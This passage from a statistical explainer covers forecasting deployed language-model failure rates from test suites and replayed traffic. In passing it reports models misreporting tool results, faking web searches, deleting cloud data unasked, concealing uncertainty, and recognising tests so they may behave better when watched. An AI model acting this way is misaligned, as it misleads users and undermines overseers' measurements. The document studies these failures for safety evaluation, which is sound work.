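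Shrinkage can also distort the weighted total when a category with most of the traffic differs from the rest. The suite's assistant refused 1 of 200 ordinary prompts. A prior worth 20 prompts at 5% would raise that rate from 0.5% to 0.91%, and the expected refusals of ordinary requests from 485 to 882 per 100,000. Ordinary requests should therefore not be pooled with harder ones. Over-refusal and harmful compliance need separate models too, since Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between them.

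## How wrong weights and unrepresentative prompts move the result

The intervals so far assume that the traffic shares are exact and that the test prompts are typical of the real requests in their category. Neither assumption is quite true, and the resulting errors can easily exceed the test's sampling error.

### Errors in the shares

Write Ŵₖ for the estimated share of category k and Wₖ for the true share. Using the wrong shares changes the weighted rate by

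error = Σ (Ŵₖ − Wₖ) × rₖ

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the share errors add up to zero: a request that labellers wrongly count in one category is missing from another. We can therefore subtract any constant from every failure rate without changing the sum. Subtracting the overall rate r̄ gives

error = Σ (Ŵₖ − Wₖ) × (rₖ − r̄)

An error in a category's estimated share of deployment traffic distorts the overall failure rate more the further that category's own failure rate is from the overall rate. If the two rates are equal, the error has no effect.

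Suppose disguised harmful requests make up 0.2% of the invented assistant's traffic, but the estimate is 0.05% because labellers mistook 150 of them per 100,000 requests for ordinary short stories. The assistant fulfils 20% of disguised requests, so the estimate misses 30 harmful replies, and the true total is 53.5 per 100,000 requests instead of 23.5. Missing 150 plainly harmful requests would add only 4.5 harmful replies. Missing 150 sensitive requests would add about 11 wrongful refusals to the estimated 685, an increase of less than 2%.

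The result also depends on which group the labellers put the missing requests in. If they had put those 150 among the plainly harmful requests, the estimate would already include them at a 3% failure rate, and the correct total would be 49 instead of 53.5. But the harmful-compliance rate would be higher, at 49 in 500, or 9.8%, compared with 53.5 in 650, or 8.2%, when the requests were placed among the ordinary ones.

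### Shares estimated from a sample

Even perfect labellers see only a sample of the traffic. If they classify N requests drawn at random, the variance of the weighted rate becomes approximately

variance = Σ Wₖ² × rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ + (1/N) × Σ Wₖ × (rₖ − r̄)²

The first sum is the earlier formula for the sampling error of the test. On its own it gives the harmful count a standard error of 4.3 per 100,000. With 10,000 labelled requests, the second sum on its own gives 4.9, and the two together give

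√(4.3² + 4.9²) = 6.5

Most of the increase comes from the disguised category, because 10,000 requests contain only about five disguised ones. The standard error of the refusal count hardly changes, because it was already 485 and the shares alone contribute about 12.

Survey statisticians call this design two-phase or double sampling. Chojnacky (1998), in *Double Sampling for Stratification*, describes its use in American forest inventories, where the Forest Service classifies a large sample of land from aerial photographs and then visits a smaller sample on the ground. He credits the theory to a 1938 paper by Neyman. According to *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026), the extra variance becomes negligible when the first sample is much larger than the second.

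That advice can mislead evaluators. There are ten times as many labelled requests (10,000) as test prompts, but the labelled requests add more error to the harmful count because only about 50 of them are harmful, compared with half of the 1,000 test prompts. The operator would have to label about 60,000 requests to keep the standard error within 10% of the original 4.3.

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it ignores the chance that a share and a failure rate are both wrong. To account for this, the evaluator can use simulation. They draw a set of shares from a Dirichlet distribution (a version of the Beta distribution for several categories), adding a half to each labelled count to set its parameters. They then draw failure rates and recompute the total, as in the earlier simulation. If the labellers found 45 plainly harmful requests and five disguised ones, the 95% interval runs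 from about 14 to 41 harmful replies per 100,000, compared with 16 to 34 when the shares were exact.

The formula's interval, 23.5 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 11 to 36. The simulated interval extends higher because a count of five is compatible with a true share more than twice the observed share, while the share can't fall below zero. If a classifier did the labelling, the evaluator can draw the classifier's error rates in the same simulation.

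None of this covers changes in traffic after the operator took the sample. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English WildChat prompts across periods, user groups and places. It used MAUVE, a similarity score that falls toward 0 as two collections of text diverge. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts but only 0.05 between places such as California and Tokyo. Traffic shares measured in one country may therefore be a poor guide to those in another, perhaps worse than old shares from the same country. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues put the largest error from changed traffic alone at a factor of about 2.5.

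MAUVE compares whole collections, so it cannot distinguish a change in the mix of categories from a change in the requests within each category. Updating the category shares corrects only the change in mix.

### Within-category shift

As before, let Rₖ be the failure rate on the real requests of category k, and rₖ the rate on the test prompts. The total error is exactly

Σ Ŵₖ × rₖ − Σ Wₖ × Rₖ = Σ (Ŵₖ − Wₖ) × rₖ + Σ Wₖ × (rₖ − Rₖ)

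Better labelling reduces only the first sum on the right. The second sum, the *within-category shift*, remains even if the operator knows every share exactly.

Suppose the assistant fulfils 1% of plainly harmful requests from real users, instead of the 3% it fulfilled in the test, perhaps because real users ask more bluntly than the builders did. The true rate is then 14.5 harmful replies per 100,000, while the estimate is 23.5. A larger test would not reveal the mistake. With 40,000 plainly harmful prompts from the same builders, the standard error for that category would fall from 3.8 to 0.4 per 100,000, but the estimate would still be 9 per 100,000 too high.

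More elaborate estimators have the same problem. For example, the doubly robust method of Guerdan and colleagues assumes "no concept drift", as importance weighting does.

### Prompts that earlier models failed on

Within-category shift is most severe when test builders select prompts because an earlier model failed on them. For example, out of 1,000 real requests that are plainly harmful, the old model might fulfil 20 and the new one 10.

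| | Old model fulfilled | Old model declined | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| New model fulfils | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| New model's failure rate | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |

A test set built from the old model's failures contains only requests like those in the first column. The new model fails on 30% of these requests, but on only 1% of requests in the whole category. Multiplying 30% by the category's traffic share would forecast 135 harmful replies per 100,000, when the correct forecast is 4.5.

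The test also omits the 980 requests that the old model handled well, so it cannot detect new failures among them. A third model that declined all 20 selected requests but fulfilled 40 of the others would get a perfect score, even though it would fail twice as often as the old one.

Random variation in the replies makes any improvement look bigger. If asked again, the old model might decline half of the 20 requests it failed on, which would lower its failure rate on the selected set from 100% to 50% without any change to the model.

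Developers have a sensible reason to build such sets. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card that its earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated", so it needed harder ones to measure further progress.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports experiments with 18 language models on test sets filtered to keep the examples that were difficult for one model. The filtering disproportionately lowered the scores of models built on the same base as the filtering model, and the models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering. A company that collects its own model's failures and then tests a competitor's model on them will probably make its own model look worse than it is.

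The filtering also favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed. In a safety test, these would include borderline requests where people disagree about whether the reply was a failure. A model could look dangerous on such a set partly because the graders are strict.

### Bounds and one-at-a-time tables

An evaluator who doesn't trust an input can recompute the result over a stated range of values. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. The ranges for the shares are 95% intervals from 10,000 labelled requests, and the ranges for the failure rates are Wilson intervals. The last two rows are guesses about within-category shift.

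| Input | Original value | Values tried | Harmful replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised share | 0.05% | 0.02% to 0.12% | 17.5 to 37.5 |
| Plainly harmful share | 0.45% | 0.33% to 0.60% | 19.9 to 28.0 |
| Disguised failure rate | 20% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 20.2 to 28.0 |
| Plainly harmful failure rate | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% | 17.7 to 33.3 |
| Real plainly harmful requests are easier | 3% | 1% | 14.5 |
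| Real disguised requests are easier | 20% | 5% | 16.0 |

The share of disguised requests has the widest range, so labelling more traffic would probably help more than writing more prompts. But a table like this understates the combined effect of several wrong inputs, because shares and failure rates multiply. Raising the share of disguised requests and their failure rate to their upper limits separately adds a total of 18.5 harmful replies, but raising both together adds 24.7.

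Setting the first four inputs all to their lowest or all to their highest values gives bounds of 8 and 66. These are much wider than the simulated interval of 14 to 41 because all four inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The bounds show the worst plausible case, while the simulation gives a better idea of what to expect. Neither range includes the last two rows of the table.

The same approach works when evaluators have recorded a feature of the test prompts but don't know how common it is in traffic. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, used it on a Michigan poll from the 2020 American presidential election. They suspected that people who followed the election closely were more likely to answer polls, but pollsters usually don't know what share of the electorate these people make up. Hartman and Huang tried every share from 0% to 100%, and Joe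 Biden's estimated lead barely changed.

The evaluators know which of the suite's sensitive prompts are medical. The assistant refused 14% of those and 2% of the other sensitive prompts. It would wrongly refuse 535 requests per 100,000 if none of the sensitive requests in traffic were medical, and 835 if all of them were. That range is narrower than one standard error of the refusal count, so finding out the medical share shouldn't be a priority for this figure.

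Engineers sometimes handle such doubts with a safety factor, for example by designing a bridge for several times the expected load. Yu and colleagues suggest using similar margins for safety benchmarks and treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. That seems wrong for test sets that builders made hard on purpose, because the failure rate in deployment may be well below the measured one, as in the example with 30% and 1%. Multiplying the measured rate by a safety factor would then make the forecast worse.

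### Tipping points

Sometimes it is easier to ask how wrong an input would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the operator has enough reviewers to deal with 40 harmful replies per 100,000 requests. Plainly harmful requests account for 13.5 of those, so the limit is reached when

13.5 + 0.20 × disguised requests = 40

which gives 132.5 disguised requests per 100,000, or a share of about 0.13%. That is just above the upper limit of 0.12% from the labelled sample. The operator could argue that its reviewers will probably cope, but would be wise to label more traffic first.

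This calculation needs a named category. Hartman and Huang also consider features that nobody has measured. For weights that average 1, the error from leaving such a feature out is

error = ρ × √(var(Y) × var(w) × R² / (1 − R²))

Here Y is the result for each respondent or prompt, and w is its weight. R² is the share of the variation in the correct weights that comes from errors in the estimated weights, and ρ is the correlation between those errors and the results. As with coarse categories, a missing feature causes no bias if it is unrelated to the results.

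They summarise the tipping point as a *robustness value* between 0 and 1. It is the value that R² and ρ² would both need to have for the error to reverse the conclusion. For the Michigan poll, which had Biden 4.57 points ahead, the robustness value was 0.11. For a North Carolina poll with Donald Trump 0.37 points ahead, it was 0.01, so a very slight fault in the weights could have changed the predicted winner. (Both polls picked the right winner.)

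Suppose the operator wants to keep over-refusal below 1%. The estimate is 0.69%, the variance of the benign prompts' results is 0.0475, and the variance of their weights is 1.38. The robustness value is about 0.01, as low as in the North Carolina example. The robustness value for harmful compliance is 0.57, with an estimate of 4.7% and a limit of 10%. The over-refusal estimate is so fragile because it is close to its limit and its weights are far more uneven.

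A high robustness value doesn't prove that the weights are right. Someone still has to judge whether a missing feature could plausibly be that strong, and for invented prompts there is often little to base that judgement on.

### Checking categories against real requests

Bounds show how much an error would matter, but measuring the within-category shift requires real requests. An operator can draw a small random sample from each category of its traffic, run the new assistant on it, and compare the failure rate with the rate on that category's test prompts.

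This is easy for ordinary requests. A random draw of 2,000 requests contains about 1,940 of them, nearly ten times as many as the suite does. Replacing the builders' 200 prompts with these would remove the shift between test and traffic and greatly reduce the sampling error.

Harmful requests are much harder to collect. To find 200 plainly harmful ones, labellers would have to read about 44,000 requests sampled uniformly at random, though using a risk classifier to guide the sampling would reduce the work. If the assistant fulfilled two of the 200, its failure rate would be 1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.6%, which still includes the 3% from the test. With ten failures in 1,000 such requests, the interval would run from 0.5% to 1.8%, which excludes 3%.

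When the operator can't run the new assistant on real requests, it can use an older assistant to estimate how rates in the test differ from rates in traffic. Suppose the old one fulfilled 6% of the plainly harmful test prompts but only 2% of the real requests in that category. If the same ratio holds for the new assistant, its 3% in the test corresponds to 1% in traffic. This is a reasonable guess when the builders wrote the prompts without looking at the old assistant's failures. If they selected prompts because the old assistant had failed on them, its test rate is close to 100% by construction, and the ratio is almost useless for estimating the new assistant's rate in traffic.

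### Are wide bounds any use?

A range of 8 to 66 harmful replies per 100,000 is sometimes enough for a manager to decide on a release. If the operator can handle 100 per 100,000, the decision is the same anywhere in the range. If it can handle only 40, the decision depends on the true rate, and the one-at-a-time table can help the operator choose what to measure next.

Another answer is that comparisons between models often survive when the absolute numbers don't. The error in an estimated difference depends on how the gap between the two models varies across categories:

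error in the difference = Σ (Ŵₖ − Wₖ) × (dₖ − d̄)

where dₖ is the difference between their failure rates in category k, and d̄ is the overall difference. If the gap is similar everywhere, wrong shares hardly affect it. The table compares the invented assistant with its predecessor and with a new candidate, at two possible shares of disguised requests.

| Model | Fails on plainly harmful | Fails on disguised | Harmful replies, 0.05% disguised | Harmful replies, 0.2% disguised |
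|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 3% | 20% | 23.5 | 53.5 |
| Predecessor | 4% | 25% | 30.5 | 68.0 |
| Candidate | 1% | 35% | 22.0 | 74.5 |

The assistant produces 23% fewer harmful replies than its predecessor at the lower share and 21% fewer at the higher one, although both models' totals more than double between the two. The reduction is similar under a within-category shift that affects both models equally: if each fulfils real plainly harmful requests at a third of its test rate, the assistant produces 22% fewer harmful replies.

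The candidate looks slightly safer than the other model if disguised requests make up 0.05% of traffic, but less safe if they make up more than 0.06%. That threshold is well within the uncertainty of the labelled sample, so an evaluator shouldn't claim that either model is safer without a better estimate of the share of disguised requests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Because Astra does better on both, changing the proportion of unsafe to harmless requests could not reverse the comparison. A different mix of unsafe requests might still reverse it if Astra does worse on some of them.

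A model with 21% fewer harmful replies than its predecessor may still produce too many to be safe enough to release, and one with an entirely new ability may have no predecessor to compare it with.

Published tests give mixed evidence on how often reweighting changes model rankings. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) applied 100,000 sets of random weights to the prompts in several benchmarks. The top two models swapped places under about half of the sets on ANLI, a test of logical inference, but there were almost no reversals on CNN/Daily Mail, a test of news summarisation.

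These random weights are a much milder test than reweighting to traffic. With 1,200 prompts, a topic that makes up 30% of the benchmark nearly always keeps between 27% and 33% of the weight. By contrast, the suite's sensitive requests fall from 60% of the benign prompts to 2.5% of benign traffic. The swaps on ANLI probably mean that the top two models were nearly tied, and the stable ranking on CNN/Daily Mail might change if the mix of topics changed a lot.

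Changes within a category can also affect models unevenly. *Brittlebench* (2026) measured how changes in the wording or format of prompts affect six open models, and found that a single change altered their ranking in 63% of cases. A ranking of six changes whenever any two neighbours swap, so this figure makes the effect look larger than it is. But the result does weaken the assumption that a shift will affect both models in a comparison equally.

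OpenAI's test on challenging prompts correctly showed that GPT-5.2 produces hateful content less often than GPT-5.1, but it greatly overstated the improvement. The prompts come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. On these prompts, the rate of hateful content fell from 15.9% for GPT-5.1 to 2.1% for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues found that the rate in production fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 replies.

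For sexual content, the failure rate on the challenging prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The test would have missed new failures on requests that older models handled well, which could explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions. But replaying ordinary requests from GPT-5.1's traffic through GPT-5.2 also predicted a fall, so changes in what users asked for, or differences between the replay and the live product, may have contributed.

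## Forecasts from test sets and from replayed traffic, checked against realised rates

An operator that can read its own traffic can test a new model on real conversations instead of writing test prompts. It takes conversations that users had with the old model, deletes the last reply, and has the new model answer. Williams and colleagues call this *deployment simulation*. They tried it on ChatGPT traffic from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and compared the forecasts with the failure rates they measured after release.

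They sampled user messages uniformly at random from the filtered slice of traffic described earlier, kept each conversation up to that message, and generated one new reply. An automated audit searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply for 20 known kinds of failure, using a fixed prompt for each kind. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine involve conduct, such as inventing the results of a web search. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. After release, the same graders assessed real replies from the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

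### Why replayed traffic needs no weights

In a uniform sample of traffic, every request has the same chance of selection, so every importance weight is 1. If disguised harmful requests make up 0.05% of traffic, they make up about 0.05% of the sample, and real users wrote them. The operator doesn't need to define strata or estimate their shares, and test builders' habits can't distort the prompts. What users ask may still change between sampling and release.

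Replaying traffic requires a much larger sample to measure rare failures precisely. Using the invented suite, with 10,000 labelled requests to estimate the traffic shares, the estimated rate of harmful replies was 23.5 per 100,000, with a standard error of 6.5. The operator would have to replay and grade about 56,000 requests to match that precision. Wrongful refusals are far more common, so about 290 requests would be enough to match the suite's precision for them.

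OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method, as tested, can't be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays, so developers still need tests aimed at rare and severe failures. The method also requires private logs. Each simulation covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how a user would react to the new model, although in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns.

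### From hard-prompt scores to production rates

OpenAI's usual pre-release tests use the *challenging prompts* described earlier. The table compares GPT-5.4's failure rate on those prompts with its rate in production. It also gives three forecasts of the production rate: one fitted to the challenging-prompt scores, one from deployment simulation, and one that repeats the rate measured for GPT-5.2, the preceding model in the study. All columns except the first show rates per 100,000 replies.

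| Kind of failure | Failed hard prompts | Production | Fitted to hard prompts | Replay | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
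| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

No single factor converts these percentages to production rates. The failure rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the production rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence. For extremism, the test found no failures in any of the four models, so it could not show the 5.6-fold rise in the production rate from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

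To turn hard-prompt scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each kind of failure:

log q = α × log x + β

Here x is a model's failure rate on the challenging prompts and q is its failure rate in production. The forecast for GPT-5.4 combines its test score with values of α and β estimated from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. With only three points to estimate two parameters, chance can easily change the slope of the line.

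It did for sexual content. The first three rows below are the data used for the fit, and the last is the prediction target.

| Model | Failed hard prompts | Production rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 |

Among the first three models, those with worse test scores did better in production. Fitting the line to these figures gives an α of about −0.96, so when the test failure rate doubles, the predicted production rate nearly halves. GPT-5.4 had the worst test score of all, so the fitted line predicted 53.9 failures per 100,000, less than half the realised rate.

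Zero failure counts are another problem because zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues therefore add half a failure to each count. Their forecast for non-violent wrongdoing, 0.7 per 100,000, depends heavily on this addition, and the realised rate was 16 times higher. For extremism, all three earlier models also had perfect scores, so the fit had almost no information about the failure rate.

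This is a regression rather than a reweighting. For one kind of request, post-stratification multiplies the failure rate, x, by a share of traffic, W, to give q = W × x. This is the formula above with α = 1 and β = log W. The regression instead estimates α and β from past releases, which does not require knowing what share of traffic resembles the test prompts. It can therefore correct for prompts that are consistently too hard, if the relationship between test and production stays the same. It also needs production rates for several earlier models, which an outsider or a company with its first product won't have.

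The forecast would still have been wrong with α fixed at 1. Dividing the production rate for sexual content by the test failure rate gives an implied share of 0.8% of traffic for GPT-5.1 and 2.3% for GPT-5.2. Demand could have changed that much in a few weeks, but it seems more likely that failures on the selected prompts don't predict failures on ordinary ones, which is the within-category shift discussed in the previous section.

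### Which way the rates moved

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a kind of failure will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the production rate of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and challenging prompts in seven (54%). Both methods missed the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, which was the only case simulation got wrong.

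Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where Williams and colleagues count a tie at 0% as a wrong answer. That is fair, since a tie gives no warning of a change. Without extremism, however, the score is nine out of ten against seven out of ten for the hard prompts, a much less impressive gap.

Among the 14 smaller changes, simulation got eight right and hard prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance. A small change in a rare failure is hard to forecast and usually matters less. But the 92% applies only to changes that turned out to be large, and nobody knows before release which ones will.

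### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure forecast error as a ratio. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 5 per 100,000 are both off by a factor of two. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this presumably arises because some failures are always far more common than others. A forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing that ChatGPT produces more sexual content than extremism.

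Repeating the previous model's rate is therefore a harder standard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give this method a median miss of about 1.5-fold also. Its worst miss was about fivefold, for extremism. Deployment simulation had a 21-fold miss for calculator hacking (the superficial web searches described earlier), with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and a realised rate of 35.2.

In some cases, replay was clearly better than assuming the previous model's rate would hold. GPT-5.2 misreported what its tools had done in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Replay forecast 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the realised rate was 207, about three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

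For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures (the *negative log-likelihood*). This score gives more weight to common failures. Simulation forecast a rate of 127 per 100,000 for fabricated facts, and the realised rate was 322. This 2.5-fold miss worsened its score about 40 times as much as its 3.5-fold miss on extremism. Simulation scored better than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. A test of whether it was better overall gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence of an improvement.

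Williams and colleagues point out that simulation forecast better than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. Selecting these categories favours simulation, because the previous rate is a bad forecast when rates change a lot. In the other nine categories, simulation was closer in only three. They suggest that the replay has a fixed bias, which matters most when the true rate has barely changed.

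The timing of the forecasts also limits what the comparison can prove. The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before it had looked at the outcomes. It later found two mistakes. A programming error had made the hard-prompt forecasts worse, and the team had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a poor forecast.

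| Version | p-value against previous rate | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting both mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts from before the release didn't significantly beat either alternative. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so there is still little evidence about how the method performs before the outcomes can be known.

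The same graders produced the forecasts and the realised rates, so any false flags would inflate both. The measured rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so false flags must be very rare there. For more common failures, false flags could make a forecast look more accurate than it is.

### Replay environment and changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because users now ask for different things, or because the replay didn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The total error, as a ratio, is then

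forecast / realised = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / realised)

In the first fraction on the right, the model and the replay software are the same, so only the traffic differs. In the second, the traffic is the same, so the error comes from the replay. Suppose GPT-5.4 fails 10 times per 100,000 in replays of old traffic, 20 times in replays of new traffic, and 60 times in production. The forecast is too low by a factor of six, which is a factor of two from the traffic times a factor of three from the replay. The two errors can also cancel. If the production rate had been 10, the forecast would have been right even though both parts were off by a factor of two.

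The replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues mainly blame software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. That is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a replay but can't control what users ask. However, these models were released a few months apart and had similar abilities. A model that can do something entirely new may attract requests that hardly appear in old logs.

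An operator can estimate the replay's bias before release by replaying the old model on its own traffic and comparing the result with its known production rate. It can then forecast the new model's rate by multiplying that production rate by the ratio of the new model's replayed rate to the old model's. For hate, the replayed rate was 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 and 25.1 with GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's production rate of 17.8 by the ratio of these rates gives a forecast of 31, closer to the realised 39.0 than the direct forecast of 25.1. Across the nine kinds of failure in the table of forecasts, this correction would have reduced the median error from about 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold. The calculation was made after the outcomes were known and covers only nine cases, so the improvement could be luck.

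Tools make a realistic replay much harder. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, and an unreleased model shouldn't run them on live systems. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, another language model simulated the tools' responses. It could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some network services. A judge model then saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

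Real conversations also give the model few signs that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell real use from tests, labelled 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For several conventional tests of coding, mathematics and alignment, the figure was close to 100%. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would fail less often on a test than on the same request from a user, and no set of traffic weights could correct for that difference.

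### The same method on WildChat

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts by replaying 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset for each of three models. These forecasts missed the production rate by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would have the lower production rate 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations that are two to three years old, but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

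Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. They found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Such a forecast can distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but it can't show whether a rate has doubled. The replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its production rate, even though the replayed conversations predated the behaviour.

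The forecasts were much worse for failures tied to agent tasks, which WildChat hardly contains. An outsider who knew ChatGPT's current mix of topics could reweight the WildChat results to match it. This might well improve the forecasts for ordinary chat, but it would do little for agent tasks.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. For failures such as concealing uncertainty, OpenAI's grader normally reads that reasoning to judge what the model knew. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average forecast error for misaligned conduct from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest increase for concealed uncertainty, where the error about tripled.

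They also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the replies. For the 11 models that appeared in both comparisons, the ranking was almost the same as in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations. But there were no production rates to check either ranking against, and the judge came from OpenAI, as did some of the models it judged. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but this is only mildly reassuring because o3 is also an OpenAI model. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict failures less well for other companies' products.

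### Oversampling risky conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest finding rarer failures by sampling more heavily from conversations where a failure is likely, then weighting the results to correct for this. They haven't tested it, but the arithmetic is the same as for sampling a log with a risk classifier.

Suppose the new model fails in one conversation in ten million, and a classifier can pick out a risky 1% of conversations that contain 90% of the failures. With a million replays drawn uniformly, the operator has about a 10% chance of seeing any failure. If half of the million come from the risky group instead, it should see four or five, and the chance of seeing at least one is 99%. Each risky conversation gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The expected total is

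4.5 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 1.98 = 0.1 failures per million

which is the true rate of one in ten million.

The other 99% of conversations contain a tenth of the failures, but the sample will almost certainly include none of those, so a typical estimate will be slightly too low. If the sample did include one, its weight of 1.98 would make the estimate about 20 times too high. If the classifier learned what is risky from the old model's failures, it may also give low scores to conversations where the new model fails for a new reason. The operator should therefore keep a large uniform sample alongside the risk-based one.

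### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts when it releases a model. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, it replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's traffic and estimated that 0.056% of turns would violate its harassment policy. The forecast covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected fewer violations in the product, where other safeguards also operate. It also warned that some of its estimates had significant biases.

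In July, the card for GPT-5.6 Sol put harassment at 8.6 per 100,000, 85% below the figure in the earlier card. Most of this predicted drop seems to come from changes in the measurement, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it replayed both with the same software.

Those changes also prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts. OpenAI says the new production rates aren't comparable with its earlier estimates, and that it will make validation a priority for future cards. An operator could avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and running them once more after release, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4.

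The GPT-5.6 card forecasts changes by comparing one replay with another, which cancels any bias that affects both models equally. It predicts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40% relative to GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and that bad replies on mental health will fall by about 40%. OpenAI selected these changes at a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for testing many categories, so one or two of the reported changes could easily be noise.

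It also reports the error from the replay itself, measured by running GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's traffic. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned conduct. These figures exclude any error from changes in what users ask.

OpenAI compared one forecast in the GPT-5.6 card with later use, though only roughly. It replayed its employees' coding tasks and predicted from the results that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would be more frequent with Sol. When employees then used the model, monitoring found increases "of similar magnitude".

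In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding tasks where either model showed such awareness gave a similar reduction, 57%, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

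## Publishing rates by category beside one weighted figure

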